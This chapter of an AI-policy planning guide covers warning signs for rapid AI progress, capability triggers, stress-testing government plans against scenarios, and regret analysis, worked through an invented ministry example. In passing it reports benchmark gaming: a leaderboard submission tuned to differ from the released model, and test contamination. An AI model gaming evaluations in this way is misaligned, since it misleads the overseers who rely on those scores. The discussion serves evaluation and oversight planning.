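A warning sign has to come early enough to act on. In Locked Door, waiting times at contract laboratories double in the first half of 2030. That would be striking evidence, but the minister would miss her deadline before anyone had confirmed it.

A warning sign also has to distinguish between the scenarios. Silence from Northgate fits Locked Door, but it fits Plateau just as well, because a company whose latest training run had failed would also be silent. Even a reliable measurement may not separate them. Sarma and colleagues give their highest rating for robustness to trends in computing power, capital investment and the general shift of forecasts towards earlier dates, but the rating concerns how consistent and independent a signal is, not how well it predicts. Spending on chips could rise steeply for years before either a plateau or a takeoff, so the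 ministry could not tell which was coming even from an exact figure.

A warning sign doesn't have to distinguish between scenarios that call for the same action. An access agreement would be useful in both Steady Climb and Locked Door, so the ministry can safely start negotiating one on evidence that fits both.

Someone with no stake in the result should do the measuring. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed to it did not know this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. This gave outsiders good reason to doubt the score, though it may have been correct.

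Finally, a sign should be hard to game. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Meta, which submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversational style to a public leaderboard but released a substantially different model. A score can also mislead when nobody intends it to. When researchers hid one of the answer options in questions from MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, GPT-4 guessed the missing option 57 per cent of the time, which suggests it may have seen the questions in training. Testers can reduce both problems by keeping their questions private and replacing them often.

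These requirements conflict. The earliest evidence of rapid progress is inside the AI companies, which are the least independent observers. National statistics are independent and hard to manipulate, but they arrive late. The team will therefore need several warning signs with different weaknesses.

### RAND's indicators and its two triggers

Sarma and colleagues propose five areas to watch. Language models largely drafted their review, and the authors checked it. The review synthesizes published work, so the list is a sensible starting point but not new evidence. The table adds a last column showing who is likely to hold the information.

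| Area | What to monitor | Question it bears on | Who holds the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about new problems | Tests that reward generalisation over memory | Are present methods enough? | Outside testers, once they have access |
| Automation of AI research | The share of research and engineering that AI does, and its part in new research directions | Could AI speed up its own development? | Developers |
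| Economic use | Productivity, and adoption beyond trials | How far do effects lag behind ability? | Employers and statistical offices |
| Investment in computing | The cost of training runs, and whether larger ones still bring better results | Are the returns to scale running out? | Developers, with outside estimates |
| Sensitive capabilities | Tests of skills in cyberattack, biology and autonomous operation | Is theoretical knowledge becoming practical ability? | Government agencies and developers |

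The areas to watch will probably stay relevant longer than any one measurement of them. In early 2026 the review put the leading models well below expert level on FrontierMath, but by September one of them had solved almost all of its hardest problems. Sarma and colleagues conclude that yearly assessments would be too slow if AI advances quickly. They recommend continuously updating many imperfect measures, much as analysts do in quantitative finance.

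The review also gives two examples of triggers: AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own, and AI substantially automating more than 50 per cent of AI research. If either happened, planners would have to revise the assumptions behind their longer-timeline scenarios.

Both triggers describe what AI can do instead of naming a test score. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports a similar preference at a September 2025 meeting in the US Capitol. The roughly 80 participants, from government, industry and research, repeatedly preferred thresholds such as the ability to automate research or to work alone for long periods. Such thresholds are closer to what a government cares about, but somebody still has to decide how to measure them.

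### Who could observe them?

Anyone with access to an AI system could in principle check the software trigger, but they would first have to decide how often the system must succeed. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's 50 per cent time horizon was about ten times as long as its 80 per cent horizon. If horizons double every four months, a planner who requires 80 per cent success will wait about 13 months longer than one who accepts 50 per cent. The vagueness of "multiweek" matters less, since going from two weeks to four takes only one doubling, or four months.

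They would also need new tests, because two weeks of work, about 80 hours, is well beyond what METR's current tasks can measure reliably. In the invented example, the ministry's testing unit could commission 20 unpublished two-week projects. Having a professional complete each one would take 1,600 hours in total, less than a year of one person's work. But the unit could test only systems that companies sell, so a system that a developer kept to itself could pass the threshold months before anyone outside knew.

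The research trigger is much harder to observe. "More than 50 per cent" could refer to researchers' hours, tasks or spending, and a company could pass the threshold on one measure long before another. Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*) covers work that the model "leads", which is not necessarily work it substantially automates.

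METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 is probably the best that outsiders can currently hope for. Anthropic invited METR in, showed it results for unreleased models and let it interview staff. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the key evidence. But METR had the right to disclose that information had been removed and to say whether its findings depended on it.

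Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This is a reasonable concern, even if it also suits the company. It will probably apply to later assessments too, because the evidence that best explains an acceleration is also the most useful to a competitor.

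Even the full evidence might not have settled whether Anthropic had passed the 50 per cent threshold, because METR set out to measure the pace of progress, not the share of work that AI does. METR's findings do suggest that the threshold is too high for an early warning, since progress had already accelerated while people still led most of the research.

Sarma and colleagues want AI companies to keep standard records of how many experiments AI agents run, how long these last, how much of the code AI writes and how often it goes wrong. No company has much reason to go first, since the records might help its competitors or attract regulators. The Federation of American Scientists suggests secure channels for companies to report incidents and concerns without fear of unclear or punitive responses.

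A small country has little power to demand either. The ministry could ask for less, such as a yes-or-no answer from an independent reviewer on whether any company has passed an agreed threshold. This answer would reveal much less commercially valuable information than the evidence behind it, and it is all the minister needs to act.

### Threshold, owner and response

A low threshold gives more warning but also more false alarms. Suppose fast progress has a 10 per cent chance, and a sign would appear in 80 per cent of fast futures and 10 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 futures, it would appear in 80 of the 100 fast ones and 90 of the 900 others. Even after seeing this fairly good sign, the ministry should put the chance of fast progress at only about 47 per cent.

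If the ministry waited for two such signs, and their errors were unrelated, the figure would rise to about 88 per cent. But both signs would appear in only 64 per cent of fast futures, so the ministry would miss more than a third of them. The errors might well be related, though, for example if both signs relied on METR's data. The team decides to take cheap, reversible steps after one sign and to spend large sums only after two.

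Each trigger also needs a named official who must check it and start the response. This need became clear in the tabletop sessions, when the trade and foreign ministries each thought the other would negotiate. The response needs a deadline, a budget and any legal authority it requires, so that officials don't spend part of the warning time arguing about who may act.

| Trigger | Who measures it | Owner | Agreed response |
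|---|---|---|---|
| A model on sale completes at least 10 of 20 unpublished two-week software projects | The ministry's testing unit, within a month of release | Head of the unit | Ask the cabinet within 14 days for authority to negotiate access |
| Progress at a leading AI company is at least three times as fast as before October 2025 | Independent reviewers with access to the company | Chief scientific adviser | Revise the dates and probabilities within 30 days |
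| One in ten of the ministry's grant-holders has replaced a research post with AI | The ministry's annual survey | Director of research funding | Redesign the next year's doctoral places |

The software threshold is 10 projects out of 20 because waiting for 16 could delay the ministry by more than a year. In the Locked Door path, an ordinary commercial model would probably pass the threshold well before July 2029. This might also happen in Steady Climb, but the ministry would want to negotiate there too.

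Sarma and colleagues recommend explicit triggers for reassessment but are wary of "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. They point out that AI has passed professional examinations and mastered tests that were meant to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of specifying thresholds and appropriate responses in advance. But it could also be that thresholds achieve little when nobody has agreed to act on them. The ministry makes the first step automatic by requiring the head of the testing unit to go to the cabinet, but it leaves the larger decisions to people, and the cabinet may still refuse.

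### Testing a plan against each scenario

Triggers determine when the ministry acts, but it still has to find out which of its three proposals are worth acting on. The usual method is a policy stress test, also called wind tunnelling, in which people judge how a plan would work in each scenario. The Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* describes a workshop for up to 16 people. An organiser introduces the scenarios and policy options, then each group spends an hour imagining that one scenario has come true and rating every option in it. The groups may not change their scenario to make an option work better. They then combine their ratings in one table and discuss the differences. A timed worksheet, *Policy Stress-testing* (2024), fits all this into two hours and 25 minutes.

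The toolkit has three ratings: robust, redundant and in need of modification. The office's template, *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024), replaces "redundant" with "will not work". It's better to keep both, because they describe different failures. A computing centre is redundant if researchers can easily rent what they need elsewhere, in which case the ministry has wasted money. If the country has chips but no model to run on them, the centre does not work, and the minister may have neglected other measures because she was relying on it.

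The ministry's officials use all four ratings:

| Scenario | Computing centre | Doctoral training | Testing unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Modify: build a smaller one | Robust | Redundant: other countries' tests are enough |
| Everyday Tools | Robust | Modify: teach students to work with AI | Robust |
| Steady Climb | Redundant: capacity is easy to rent | Modify: train people to direct and check AI | Modify: share the work with other countries |
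| Locked Door | Will not work: there is no model to run | Robust | Modify: secure access to the systems first |
| Second Invention | Modify: buy chips once the new method's needs are clear | Modify: add courses on the new method | Modify: write new tests |

According to the toolkit, the ministry could take forward an option that works in every scenario and should revise one that works in none. If an option works in only some scenarios, the ministry can make it a contingency plan or alter it to suit more of them. None of the three proposals works in every scenario. Doctoral training never fails outright, but in three scenarios the students need to learn different things. The testing unit needs access to the systems it is supposed to test, so the officials add the access agreement to that proposal. They make the computing centre a contingency plan.

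People who test a policy they favour tend to find that it works. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) lists confirmation bias as the method's limitation, and the UK toolkit warns of groupthink and defensiveness. The ministry gives each proposal to the official who likes it least. The toolkit also calls a single workshop "rough and ready" and recommends several rounds for a complicated policy.

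The choice of scenarios can also leave a plan's weaknesses untested. The Government Office for Science describes how the UK's health department adapted the 2026 AI scenarios. The department assumed AI would be highly capable and used only three of the five scenarios, leaving out the two in which progress slows. This choice suited its question, which was how the health system would use and govern advanced AI. The department then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and others to check whether its versions were credible. But the exercise could not have exposed a plan that fails if AI is less capable than expected, such as one to train fewer radiologists.

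The Government Office also recommends testing plans against shocks by asking what would happen if a policy that ought to work failed, a familiar trend stopped, or something nobody expected happened. For example, one of the ministry's policies might fail because AI companies hire away every competent tester within a year. This could happen in all five scenarios, so comparing them would not reveal it.

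### Scenario scrutiny

In a stress test, planners start with a scenario and work out how the plan would do in it. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* starts with the policy instead, and recommends that whoever proposes it write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. If they can't, the policy probably has a serious flaw.

The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether everyone in the story is acting in their own interest. For example, a government might plan to retrain office workers whose jobs AI has taken, as governments did after earlier waves of automation. The writer then has to name the new jobs, estimate how many there are, and explain why AI or robots won't soon take those too. Answering these questions shows what the policy depends on. Retraining may still be useful, since slower progress would leave more time and more jobs.

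The AI Futures Project found a gap in its own plan this way. It wanted the United States and China to agree to pause before either had an AI system that could outperform the best human programmers. A solid agreement would need technology to verify compliance, and much of that technology did not exist. The project went back to an earlier point in the scenario and added a crash programme to develop the technology, which changed the policies it now prioritises.

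A policy can also stay in force throughout a scenario without changing what happens. The project's example is a law that makes AI companies liable for harm. In AI 2027, the threat of a lawsuit would hardly affect the leading company's choice between stopping a system it doesn't trust and staying ahead of China. The project accepts that such a law might still prevent lesser harms. It advises supporters of a modest policy to write a scenario in which the policy matters, then ask how much they had to change the story to make it matter.

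In the invented example, an official tries this with the computing centre. He starts from Locked Door and looks for a version in which the centre helps. The centre needs a model that the country may run on its own chips, so he adds an open-weight model nearly as good as Northgate's. But this contradicts the premise of Locked Door, because anyone could then download a system almost as capable as the one Northgate is holding back. The centre protects the country against a shortage of chips, but not against losing access to the best models. The team also gets another warning sign from the exercise, the gap between the best open-weight model and the best one on sale.

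One reader of the proposal objected that leaders do not always act in their country's interests, and that a public insult could change a government's policy on AI. The AI Futures Project allows for irrational behaviour but wants the writer to explain it. That is fair, but a writer who has already decided how the scenario ends can explain almost any behaviour.

Passing the test is only a minimum requirement. The project compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. The client should insist on seeing a blueprint, but shouldn't award the contract just because the builder has one. Scrutiny is therefore most useful for eliminating weak proposals, and the stress test is better for comparing the rest.

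### What to do whatever happens

Sarma and colleagues separate investments that are useful in every scenario from strategies that make sense on only one timeline. For governments, the investments are technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking progress and forums for international coordination, none of which depends on a particular date or design. The strategies tied to one timeline include strict near-term safety requirements, which make sense if powerful AI is close, and waiting to see what happens to jobs, which makes sense if it isn't.

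The Federation of American Scientists calls the first group "no-regrets" actions, but "low-regret" would be more accurate. Money for a testing unit could have paid for something else, and in Plateau the ministry would regret spending it.

Sarma and colleagues also match each type of policy to the evidence that should guide it. Security measures should be guided by AI capabilities, while help for workers can follow observed job losses and other economic effects. But governments need years to create retraining places and better unemployment insurance, so they have to prepare these programs before they see the losses. Support for research, computing infrastructure and training should continue regardless of anyone's timeline.

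The advice on research and infrastructure applies to two of the ministry's proposals but doesn't settle either. It is a good argument against cutting the science budget whenever a forecast changes, since programmes take years to pay off and are expensive to restart. It doesn't help the minister choose between chips and doctorates, whose value varied widely between scenarios in the stress test.

### Should the shortest timeline come first?

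Some planners argue that governments should prepare first for the earliest plausible date, because preparing too late would do more harm than preparing too early. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s, before anyone is ready, dangerous systems may be in use without safeguards, and regulators may have to improvise. If it arrives in 2050, a government that began in the 2020s will have paid early for experts, tests and monitoring, but it can use them in the meantime.

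The opposing argument is that early preparation has drawbacks that are easy to overlook. Money spent on a speculative emergency can't be spent on present problems. Hasty regulation may favour large companies that can afford to comply, discourage open-source development and hold back defensive uses of AI. These losses attract less attention than an imagined catastrophe because nobody can count the research that people never began. Sarma and colleagues add that the argument for preparing early, taken to extremes, can justify almost any amount of spending.

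They recommend actions that do reasonably well on every timeline, except in security, where they would plan for the shorter of the plausible timelines. This is sensible, but it leaves out how long each action takes to have an effect. Suppose a measure costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 30 if powerful AI arrived by 2029. If the measure is certain to be ready in time, it is worth buying whenever the chance of AI arriving by then is above one in 30. If the measure has only a one-in-five chance of being ready, the chance of AI arriving by then must be above one in six.

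The short-timeline argument is therefore strongest for measures that are quick as well as cheap. In the invented example, the testing unit could be working within a year. A doctoral student who starts in autumn 2027 would finish two years after AI arrived, so an arrival in 2029 isn't a reason to expand doctoral training, though the ministry may have other good ones. Sarma and colleagues accept that many of the preparations they recommend would come too late on the shortest timelines, so they recommend beginning at once with whatever governments can do quickly.

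### Three plans and their regrets

The ministry now has to combine its proposals into a plan. The officials compare three:

- **Act now:** pay for all three proposals in full in 2027.
- **Wait:** spend the money on ordinary research and decide again in 2029.
- **Build capacity:** set up the testing unit, secure a site and a grid connection for the computing centre, prepare the access agreement, and spend the rest only after a trigger.

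They score each plan from 0 to 10 on how well it would serve the country's research under slow, continued and fast progress. All the scores are invented.

| Plan | Slow | Continued | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Wait | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Build capacity and act on a trigger | 7 | 7 | 6 |

The regret of a plan is the difference between its score and the best score any plan gets in the same future. The best scores are 9 for slow progress, 7 for continued progress and 8 for fast progress. Subtracting gives these regrets:

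| Plan | Slow | Continued | Fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Wait | 0 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Build capacity and act on a trigger | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A planner who wants to minimize the largest possible regret should build capacity. That plan is the best in only one of the three futures, but it is close to the best in the other two.

This result depends on the trigger coming in time. If the warning is late, the ministry might still be negotiating when the licensing rule takes effect, and the plan's score under fast progress could fall from 6 to 2. Its regret in that scenario would rise to 6, making acting now the best choice, with a largest regret of 5. Building capacity remains the best choice only while its score under fast progress is above 3. A minister who doubts that her officials would notice the sign, or that the cabinet would respond to it, has a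 good reason to spend the money now.

The rule also leaves out probabilities. The officials gave their end state a 30 per cent chance by the end of 2032, which leaves about 70 per cent for slow progress. If they split that 30 per cent into 20 per cent for continued progress and 10 per cent for fast progress, waiting has the highest average score at 7.3, compared with 6.9 for building capacity and 4.8 for acting now. With slow progress still at 70 per cent, building capacity scores higher than waiting only if the chance of fast progress is above 20 per cent.

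Another weakness is that the answer can depend on plans nobody would choose. Suppose someone adds a reckless plan that scores 0 under both slow and continued progress but 14 under fast progress, on a scale extended to fit it. Every other plan's regret under fast progress then rises by 6. The largest regrets become 6 for acting now, 8 for building capacity, 9 for the reckless plan and 14 for waiting. Acting now therefore wins, although the original three plans have not changed. Planners should remove unrealistic options before they calculate regrets.

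The officials recommend building capacity. They tell the minister that, by their own probabilities, this scores 0.4 points lower on average than waiting but 6 points higher if progress is fast. She decides whether the protection against fast progress is worth the lower average.

### When to rewrite the scenarios

The UK government replaced its 2023 AI scenarios after about three years, but even yearly updates can be too infrequent. The *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025 and needed updates that October and November because AI was advancing too quickly for an annual report to stay current.

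Most news calls for smaller changes. If a model does better on a test than the ministry expected, officials can move the dates and adjust the probabilities using the existing conditional tree. They need new scenarios when a critical uncertainty is resolved, when something important happens that fits none of the scenarios, or when two scenarios no longer lead to different decisions. For example, if the leading AI countries signed a binding agreement to accept one another's safety tests, Everyday Tools and Locked Door would both need replacing because they assume low cooperation.

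The team decides to check its warning signs every month, revise the probabilities every quarter and rewrite the scenarios within two years. It will keep each old set of scenarios with its date and probabilities, so that nobody can later remember the forecasts as better than they were. It will also record every change to a trigger before the next measurement, because officials who dislike the agreed response will be tempted to raise the threshold as AI approaches it.

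If reviewers find that progress at a leading company has tripled in speed, Take-Off will move from the reserve list into the main set. The team's rules had kept it out, so the officials agree now to make an exception.
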